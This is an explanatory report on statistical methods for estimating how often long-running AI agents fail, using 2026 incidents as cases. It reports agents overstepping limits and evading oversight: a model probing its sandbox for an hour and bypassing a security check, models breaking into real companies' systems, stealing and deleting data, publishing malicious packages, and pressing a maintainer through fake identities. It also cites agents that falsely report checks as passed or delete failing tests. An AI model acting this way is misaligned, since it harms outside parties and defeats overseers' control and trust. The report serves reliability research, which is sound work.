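These results limit what anyone can know about a system's reliability before wide use. They don't rule out achieving high reliability or learning of it later. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, whose users reportedly learned from long experience with many copies that the switches kept to a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back after twenty years, they stand by their basic message but reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed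 to them. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do.

With 200,000 runs a month, the company can check a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs within a few days of full use. Checking a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes a month and a half, and by then the company has already released the agent.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Engineers know something about a system before its first real run, from tests, from the design and from experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that strong confidence in a very reliable system must come mainly from such knowledge, because a feasible test adds little. But this knowledge is hard to turn into a prior, which is a curve that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10 million",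 but would struggle to defend a complete curve. When a test produces no failures, the result can depend heavily on the parts of the curve that the engineer made up.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a way around this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, and they and others developed it into conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only what the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

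Before any runs, the conclusion is pessimistic because even a small chance of a high failure rate dominates the estimate. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that a failure probability is 1 in 10 million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall probability of failure is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Operation without failures can quickly reduce this kind of doubt. In one case that Bishop and colleagues calculate, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.5 per 1,000. The worst-case probability of failure is 10.5 per 1,000 before testing and falls below 0.6 per 1,000 after only 50 trials without a failure, because a system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed by then.

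To see what the method contributes for a rare failure, let θ be the engineers' prior confidence that the rate is no higher than some very low value ε, and let p be the higher rate that the company wants to rule out. After n clean runs, the most pessimistic prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds that the rate is at most p ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

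Suppose the company's engineers are 90% sure that the agent misdirects a customer list in no more than 1 run in 10 million, and the company wants to be sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 9.9 to 1 after 10,000 clean runs, which raises confidence from 90% to 90.9%. Nearly all of that confidence still comes from what the engineers believed before the cohort began.

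Reaching 95% confidence takes about 75,000 runs without a failure, a quarter of the 300,000 that the rule of three requires. If the engineers were only 50% confident at the start, they would need about 297,000 runs, almost the same as under the rule of three. If they were 10% confident, they would need about 519,000. Zhao and colleagues find the same proportions for self-driving cars: 69 million miles instead of 275 million with a strong prior, and 476 million with a weak one.

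The method requires more evidence after a failure. For a stricter target on the death rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, it takes 3.88 billion miles to reach 95% confidence even with the strong prior, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however many clean runs follow, unless the engineers can justify a further belief, such as some chance that the system has no faults.

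Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use such a belief to decide how fast a release may grow. They start from the probability that a system is free of the faults in question and work out how far ahead a clean record allows one to look. To be 95% confident that the next stage will be clean, a company needs the following prior confidence that there is no fault:

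| Next stage, relative to all clean runs so far | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equal in size | 82% |
| 10 times as large | 93% |
| 100 times as large | 95% |

Going from a 1% cohort straight to the full release is close to the case in the last row. The company would have to be about 95% sure at the start to be 95% sure at the end, so the cohort would have added almost nothing to its confidence. If each stage is only as large as all the earlier ones together, the clean runs contribute more of that confidence.

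Few people would be 82% sure that a general-purpose agent will never fail, but that confidence is more plausible for a single failure that a simple safeguard guards against. For example, if a short program in the harness blocks all email to addresses outside the company, engineers can inspect and test that program by ordinary methods, whatever the model does. Zhao and colleagues argue similarly that in cars, a relatively simple safety system may be easier to verify than the machine learning it supervises.

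Evidence from one version can carry over to the next, but only in part. In one example, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to meet the company's target. If the company is 99% sure that version B is no worse, B needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. If the company is 80% sure, B needs 170 million, more than A needed. The same limit applies when a system moves to new surroundings. In the numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), raising the number of clean scenarios in the old setting from none to 1,000 lifts confidence about the new setting only from 84% to 90%, and further clean scenarios would add little.

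Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of runs a company needs, but it relies on a claim that the company has to justify by other means. Engineers have been badly wrong about such claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and checking.

Assumptions that look cautious can also mislead. The most pessimistic prior for one question, such as the average failure rate, can be too optimistic for another, such as the chance that the rate is below a limit. The detail in the failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They find that if the log records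 failures without their type, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

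## How many kinds of failure a small cohort leaves unseen

An agent can fail in many ways, each with its own rate, and a release decision depends on all of them together. The formula for a single kind of failure extends easily to many kinds, but it then requires the rate of every kind, including those that nobody has seen.

### The share of kinds that appears

Suppose an agent has K kinds of failure, and kind i occurs in a run with probability p_i. After n runs, the expected share of kinds that have appeared at least once is the average of their separate chances:

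expected share of kinds seen = (1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n] ≈ (1/K) × Σ [1 − e^(−n·p_i)]

The average holds even if some kinds tend to occur together. As an example, take an agent with 40 kinds of failure, ten at each of four rates. It goes through a cohort of 1,000 runs and then a first month of 200,000 runs:

| Rate of each kind | Chance that the cohort shows it | Kinds seen, out of 10 | Failures in the first month | Of these, from kinds the cohort missed |
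|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 10 | 20,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 | 2,000 | 735 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 200 | 181 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |
| All 40 kinds | 43% on average | 17.4 | 22,220 | 937 |

The cohort reveals about 17 of the 40 kinds, or 43%. If a second agent had the same total failure rate but its 40 kinds were equally common, at about 1 in 360 runs each, the same cohort would reveal 94% of them. Both agents would produce about 111 failures in 1,000 runs, so the company can't tell from the total count which agent it has. The formula requires an assumed spread of rates, which the company has to get from another source.

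### Missing kinds and familiar failures

The cohort shows only 43% of the first agent's kinds of failure, but about 96% of the failures in the first month belong to kinds it has already shown. The second figure is higher because it weights each kind by how often it occurs. The ten most common kinds cause 90% of all failures, and the cohort almost certainly shows all ten.

Real failures are often skewed in this way. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, an account of Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports, describes an internal preview of Office 2010 with 9,000 users. In each program, the 20 most common bugs caused 30% to 50% of all reports. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes by coding and computer-use agents into ten families. Two families, faulty actions and faulty planning, made up about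 69% of the mistakes, while the five rarest made up less than 9%.

The 96% is the more useful figure for a help desk that has to answer complaints, but it can be badly misleading if the rare failures are also the severe ones. Suppose a failure of either of the two more common types wastes an hour of work, and a failure of one of the two rarer types wastes 1,000 hours. The kinds the cohort missed then account for 4% of the failures but 83% of the expected harm. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes a similar measure for machine-learning systems, which multiplies the probability of each poorly covered state by a weight for its consequences.

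Not all rare failures are severe, but the severe failures that remain after release are likely to be rare, because developers have a strong reason to find and fix the common ones first. In a separate safety audit of their 2,518 runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible. One agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, and the benchmark still scored its task as solved.

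### The Good–Turing estimate

A company can't count the kinds it has missed, but it can estimate how often they will occur. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and it uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Here is an invented log from 1,000 runs of the company's coding agent:

| Failure | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Reports a check as passed without running it | 40 |
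| Edits files outside the requested folder | 9 |
| Stops halfway and reports the task as finished | 4 |
| Deletes a test that it could not make pass | 2 |
| Overwrites a colleague's changes | 2 |
| Leaves a rented server running | 1 |
| Pastes an internal address into a public bug report | 1 |
| Upgrades a library that other teams share | 1 |

If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is:

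P(the next run shows a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

This works because any of the 1,000 runs was equally likely to come last. Exactly three of them show a kind of failure that none of the other 999 runs show, so 3 in 1,000 estimates the chance that the last run showed a new kind of failure. The chance for the next run is slightly lower, on average by no more than 1/n.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the expected chance of a new kind of failure depends almost entirely on how many kinds appear in the sample once, twice, three times and so on, so the company doesn't need to know the total number of kinds or the spread of their rates. For the agent with 40 kinds, a cohort of 1,000 runs should contain about 4.7 kinds seen once. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.47% per run, which matches the 937 failures in 200,000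 runs. For the log above, 0.3% means about 600 failures a month of kinds not on the list.

This estimate rests on only three kinds of failure seen exactly once. If that count follows a Poisson distribution, a rough 95% range for the estimate is 0.06% to 0.9%. Even if no kind had been seen exactly once, the chance of an unseen kind could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Guarantees that hold for every possible spread of rates are far weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one in which, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n). For 1,000 runs, that is 16 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for an estimate of 0.3%.

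The estimate can also be too high when one run shows several kinds of failure that no other run shows. If the agent left the server running and pasted its address into the bug report in the same run, only two runs showed something unique, and the chance of a surprise is nearer 0.2%. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, therefore count the runs that contain at least one unique kind. In their tests on real software, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. The correction suits agents because their mistakes cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a coding agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one.

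### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers face a similar problem when a long test finds no bugs. They often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program millions of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as an animal caught by an ecologist, and the input's path through the program's code as the animal's species.

In one test of an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours without causing a crash. It had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. By 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and had taken only 95 paths exactly once, so the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's display shows the time since the last new path, but Böhme found that an estimate based on that time can change by a factor of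 10,000 within seconds.

Böhme counts an input that crashes the program as a new species. The chance of a new species is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, the chance that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far. Paths are plentiful, so testers can calculate this limit before seeing any failure. A company could do something similar by counting the combinations of tools and systems an agent uses. The limit would be less reliable, because an agent can falsely report success after a familiar series of actions. Such a run would count as new only if a reviewer recognised it as a failure.

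Böhme also estimates the total number of species with a formula called Chao1. If S is the number of species seen, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice, the estimated total is close to S + f₁²/(2f₂). After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,370. This was probably too high, since after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. For the agent with 40 kinds of failure, the estimate is too low. The expected counts from 1,000 runs give a total of about 23, because the rarest kinds add almost nothing to f₁ or f₂. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

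### What discovery curves can forecast

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds of failure found against the number of runs. The agent with 40 kinds should show 18% of them after 100 runs, 43% after 1,000, 68% after 10,000 and 91% after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in runs adds roughly a quarter of the kinds, because the failure rates in the example are spaced by factors of ten. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates a similar logarithmic pattern for language models within a fixed field of use, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it there by counting the kinds in samples of different sizes.

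In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how many kinds of failure appear in samples of different sizes, though they studied debates between models rather than long-running agents. They sorted 3,211 failed debates under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 debates contained 81% of the labels on average, samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%.

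The curve had to reach 100% because the labels came from the same 3,211 debates, so it doesn't show that the catalogue is nearly complete. The model building the catalogue was also instructed to drop "tiny one-off labels". This makes a catalogue easier to use, but it removes the kinds seen only once, which the Good–Turing estimate depends on.

A curve can also be extended beyond the data. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount how the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and then asked how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin's formula answers such questions for a further t × n observations:

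new kinds ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − t⁴·f₄ + …

Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to fifteen times. For a second trip as long as the first, t is 1 and the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For a second trip twice as long as the first, the same fifteen counts give 8,388. Without the fifteenth count, the result is −188,220, because each further term is multiplied by a higher power of two.

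The formula is also reliable only when many kinds of failure have been observed. Applied to the eight kinds in the company's log, it gives a forecast of zero new kinds in the next 1,000 runs. If the agent had falsely reported a check 41 times instead of 40, the forecast would be two.

Orlitsky and colleagues show that smoothed versions of the formula can forecast further ahead, up to a multiple of the sample size that grows with log n. They also prove that no method can forecast much further without additional assumptions. The company wants to use 1,000 runs to forecast 200,000 more, which is well outside this range.

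For such distances, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) follows earlier work in assuming that the rates of rare kinds follow a power law. The forecast is then S × [(1 + t)^α − 1], with α = f₁/S. The company's log has eight kinds, three of them seen once, which gives a forecast of 50 new kinds in the first month. If two of the eight had been seen once, the forecast would be 22, and if four had, it would be 105. For the agent with 40 kinds, whose rates don't follow a power law, the method forecasts about 55 new kinds when only 23 are left to find.

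Even short forecasts can miss sudden changes. Böhme predicted how much of the image library's code the fuzzer would reach, and most predictions were within one percentage point. But after ten minutes, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code. The prediction for fifteen minutes was 71.7%, and the fuzzer actually reached 83.3%. The number of kinds of failure seen could jump in a similar way when users first let an agent delete files.

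### Deciding what counts as one kind

All these estimates require somebody to decide when two failures are of the same kind, and the number of kinds seen once is especially sensitive to that decision. Two reviewers could read the same 60 failures and reach different estimates. One might group the last three entries in the company's log as "changes something outside the task". No kind would then occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be zero. The other might find that the two deleted tests had different causes, as did the two overwritten files, and count all four as separate kinds. Seven kinds would then occur once, and the estimate would be 0.7%.

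Published catalogues differ just as much. Pitre and colleagues use 26 labels for 3,211 failed debates, Rahman and colleagues find 78 types among 6,967 mistakes, and *ProbeAgent* (2026) derives 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures. The agents and tasks differ too, but much of the gap must come from how finely each catalogue divides failures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) concludes that there is "no single canonical failure taxonomy".

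Reviewers disagree even when they use the same catalogue. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the same mistakes and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 for the ten families but only 0.30 for the detailed types, so Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from individual types.

Microsoft has long had this trouble with crashes, which are easier to classify because each report records where in the code the program failed. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020) describes how a grouping rule that includes a timestamp, for example, can split one bug into tens of thousands of groups with a single report each. Good–Turing would then predict many new bugs when there is only one. According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, up to 37% of the Office preview's reports may have been in the wrong group because the rules split one bug into several.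 Up to 14% of the 2008 reports of crashes in the core of Windows were in the wrong group because the rules merged different bugs.

Engineers can group failures by cause only after they have found the causes. Until then, the company can calculate the estimate with both a coarse and a fine grouping, using rules it set before reading the log. If the coarse grouping gives 0.1% and the fine one 0.7%, reporting that range represents the uncertainty better than reporting either number alone.

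### Repairs during the rollout

Developers repair failures as they find them, which changes the set of failures left to sample. If the company completely repaired all eight known kinds and introduced no new ones, only the unseen kinds would remain. The agent's entire failure rate would then be an estimated 0.3%, the Good–Turing figure, down from about 6%.

Repairs are seldom perfect, so methods for projecting reliability combine the rate of new kinds of failure with an estimate of how well the repairs work. A software handbook from CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, describes such methods. At the log's rate of 60 failures per 1,000 runs, the Good–Turing estimate for future runs is about 57 failures of known kinds and 3 of new kinds. If repairs prevent 80% of the failures of known kinds, about 11 of the 57 remain, and the total is 14 per 1,000.

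Repairs also distort the counts. If engineers fix a kind of failure after its first appearance, it can't appear again, so it stays among the kinds seen once. If the company did this with every kind in the 40-kind example, all 17 that appeared would be counted as seen once, and the estimate would be 1.7% instead of 0.47%. The company can avoid this error by blocking a known failure with a safeguard that records each attempt, so that the count continues without the harm. It could also start a new count after each repair, but each count would then cover fewer runs.

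A change to the agent can also make an old failure look new. Microsoft uses the term "failure shift" for when the same crash falls into a different group after a change, so that one bug seems to have disappeared and another to have appeared. Engineers may then spend days searching the latest changes for a fault that existed before them.

The chance of finding a given failure can also change without any repair. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of hitting a particular error rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and develop estimators that allow for it. People may likewise give an agent harder tasks once it has handled easy ones well. The kinds of failure seen only once in the first week are then a poor guide to failures in the fourth.

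## What limited use and transcript reviews of long-running agents have found

Applying these formulas to a real agent requires knowing how many runs its developer observed and how many of them failed. OpenAI and Anthropic published three relevant records in 2026. Only Anthropic gave exact counts of both runs and failures, and those runs were safety tests, not a limited deployment.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

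OpenAI designed an internal model to work on its own for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. A limited group inside OpenAI also used the model under monitoring. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that this use had revealed unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

In one of the failures, the model publicly posted results that OpenAI had told it to post only to Slack, a workplace chat service. OpenAI had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it had found a significant improvement. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment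 that was supposed to block outside access, and then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. Earlier models had given up on this step.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Six successive record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A leaked training method may do little damage, but if the model had posted a password or a customer's data, closing the request would also have been too late to keep others from seeing it.

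In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it looked for a way around the check and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions on long runs, and added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it until the user checks it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

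The replay is fairly weak evidence about future failures. It covered only situations where OpenAI had already seen the model fail, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such failures. A replayed run also doesn't always repeat the original action, because models behave partly at random and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment exactly. The label "low severity" seems partly due to luck. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

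### What a reader can't conclude without a run count

OpenAI published no number of runs and no failure rate for the period before the pause or the weeks after it. The company could justify the pause without these figures, but readers need the number of runs to judge how low a failure rate they can infer from the report of no serious circumvention since then. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would be compatible with a serious failure rate as high as 1 in 100 runs, and 30,000 clean runs with a rate as high as 1 in 10,000.

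The missing numbers also make it impossible to calculate how much the new safeguards helped. Suppose serious failures occurred in 1 run in 1,000 before the pause, and the model completed 500 runs after it. Even if the safeguards had no effect, there would be a 61% chance that none of those 500 runs would have a serious failure.

No one outside OpenAI can calculate a Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure, because OpenAI described a few examples and did not publish a full log.

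### Tens of millions of runs without a top-level alert

In March 2026, four months before this account, OpenAI published much more reassuring results. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the company had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming (an agent secretly and consistently pursuing its own goals). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking the agents as a test. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately.

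If "tens of millions" means at least ten million, moderate alerts occurred in at most about 1 run in 10,000. That rate includes the deliberate tests and any false alarms, so it is not a failure rate. For the highest level, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million runs, far lower than a few thousand runs could establish. This bound assumes that the monitor detects every such failure and that each conversation is one run.

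Even a bound this low could reveal little about the long-running model. OpenAI explains that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying. Even with more runs, a record of agents that give up early would contain almost no information about what an agent will do after an hour of trying.

Under the cautious method described earlier, if OpenAI had been 80% sure that the new model was no worse than the old ones, even a perfect record for the old models would have justified at most 80% confidence in the new model before its first run. The engineers also had a specific reason for doubt, because they had designed the new model to keep working for longer.

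The top-level alerts, of which there were none, also covered only the most extreme misalignment. In the examples OpenAI published in July, the model went too far in pursuing an assigned task and showed no sign of secret goals. Under the March system, such failures might have triggered only moderate alerts. The two publications are therefore consistent, but a reader who took the March figures as a general safety record would not have expected the failures reported in July.

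### Anthropic's search through its evaluation runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

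The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In each evaluation, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

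Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim, a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude copied the company's user data and deleted records. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's web application. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

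The July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. It reported in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

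The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In January 2026, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, and even the shortest of the seven runs was more than ten times that long.

All seven runs were evaluations, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases. Anthropic found that the safeguards of its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three July incidents when it tested them. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out a cyberattack. For some customers, however, deployment is closer to these evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without those safeguards.

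Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR had not published a report on these four incidents by early December 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the Hugging Face incident. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. For now, both the counts and the interpretation of the four incidents come from Anthropic, which made the models.

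### Nearly the same failures, very different rates

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, even though the larger search found one more failure. That search covered training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Adding such transcripts lowers the measured failure rate without making any agent safer.

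The smaller total is better suited to estimating risk because it counts only runs in which Claude had a chance of reaching outside systems. But it is out of date because it omits the runs that Anthropic missed in July. Anthropic has not said how many there were, so nobody outside the company can calculate the corrected rate. Four of the six runs also shared a target and a misconfiguration, which makes them weaker evidence about the rate than four unrelated failures would be.

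Rates are much higher when the test conditions encourage this kind of failure. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the Mythos 5 rate would be 10% to 36%.

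Anthropic also built a simulation that combined features of its own incidents and AISI's. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world rates, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in deployment.

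| Runs examined | Number | Runs with the unwanted actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search, several models | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search, many kinds of transcript | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, one challenge, seven models | 122 | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic, simulation, Mythos 5 | 150 | about 123 | 4 in 5 |

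Anthropic's two searches looked for break-ins at real organisations, while AISI and the simulation also counted attempts to deceive people. These different definitions of an unwanted action can't account for most of the gap between the rates. Mythos 5 appears in every row, and the rows differ most in whether the connection was open, whether the task had a permitted solution, and whether somebody was trying to provoke a failure. A customer can't use any of these rates to predict how often Mythos 5 will fail at ordinary work.

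### Whether one repair is enough

Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the incidents between July and September. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and treated real systems as part of the exercise. If that were the whole cause, cutting off internet access would eliminate this kind of failure.

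By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had two problems of their own. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The September diagnosis doesn't change the number of incidents in July, but it implies that similar failures could occur even where every connection is configured correctly. Anthropic found some support for this in simulated software tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in about 60% of runs, although Mythos 5.1 never did.

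Anthropic also revised a hopeful conclusion it had drawn from a single run. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, and in July the company took this as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later resampled the run by restarting the model many times from the same point in the transcript, with another model simulating the environment's responses. The research model backed away in only about 5% of these reruns. The simulated responses may have affected its behaviour, but Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky. A single transcript, whether it ends well or badly, shows only one of the things the agent might have done.

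### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI considers its experience a good argument for iterative deployment, in which a developer gives a system to a limited group and learns from the results before expanding access. It argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. Limited access allowed the company to notice the problems and pause. It then built evaluations from real failures, and improving the model's performance on them also made it behave more safely in actual use.

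Anthropic's experience supports the claim that evaluations miss problems. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of being real or simulated and no solution within the permitted scope.

OpenAI may not have needed real use to find its models' failures. The NanoGPT failure took about an hour to appear in an internal evaluation, so a longer evaluation in a better-sealed environment might have revealed it without public consequences. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations intended for shorter runs may miss such behaviour, and plans to test its models over longer runs.

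A more serious objection is that a limited deployment reveals a failure by letting it happen, and the first failure may be the harm the developer wanted to prevent. OpenAI could close its model's pull request but could not undo the disclosure of the method to other contestants. Anthropic discovered some of its models' break-ins months after they happened. AISI found no real-world harm from its own incident, but it credits human vigilance and says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

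The same examples weaken the case for relying on more testing before deployment instead. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened during such tests, which protect outsiders only if the agent can't reach them.

Iterative deployment can reduce repeat failures, but stopping an agent after it fails doesn't make the first failure less likely. In the earlier example, an agent was expected to misdirect ten customer lists in a million runs. If the company starts with 10,000 runs, repairs the flaw if it appears, and otherwise releases the agent without further checks, the expected number of errors falls only to about nine, because there is about a 90% chance that the flaw won't appear in those first runs. If the company keeps watching after the full release and stops at the first error, the expected number falls to about one. Under both plans, the chance of at least one misdirected list is still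 above 99.99%.

Iterative deployment therefore works well for failures that a company can tolerate once. If even one failure is unacceptable, the company needs safeguards in place beforehand, such as limits on what an agent can do. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, head of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, says he expects more such incidents and that safety increasingly depends on which powers an agent has and "which actions require approval".

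OpenAI's proposal includes some protection of this sort, since its new monitor can pause a run. This prevents the first harm only if the monitor recognises the danger before the harmful step. The objection is strongest where people examine transcripts only after a run. Anthropic says that, before the July incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended.

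## How run length changes what a cohort can show

OpenAI's model worked for about an hour before it found a way out of its sandbox, and the Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work. Counting runs gives each of these the same weight as a 45-second turn. When runs differ this much in length, agents' total working time is a better measure of what a cohort has tested.

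### Counting hours of work

The unit is the run-hour, one hour of one agent's work. Suppose the company's agent has a flaw that causes one failure per 10,000 run-hours on average, and every hour of work is equally risky. The hazard rate is the chance of failure in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Here it is a constant, λ = 1/10,000 per hour, and a run of L hours fails with this probability:

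P(failure in a run of length L) = 1 − e^(−λL)

For a whole cohort, the total number of run-hours takes the place of L:

| Cohort | Run-hours | Chance that a given run fails | Chance that the cohort shows the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of half an hour | 500 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 runs of 20 hours | 20,000 | 1 in 500 | 86% |

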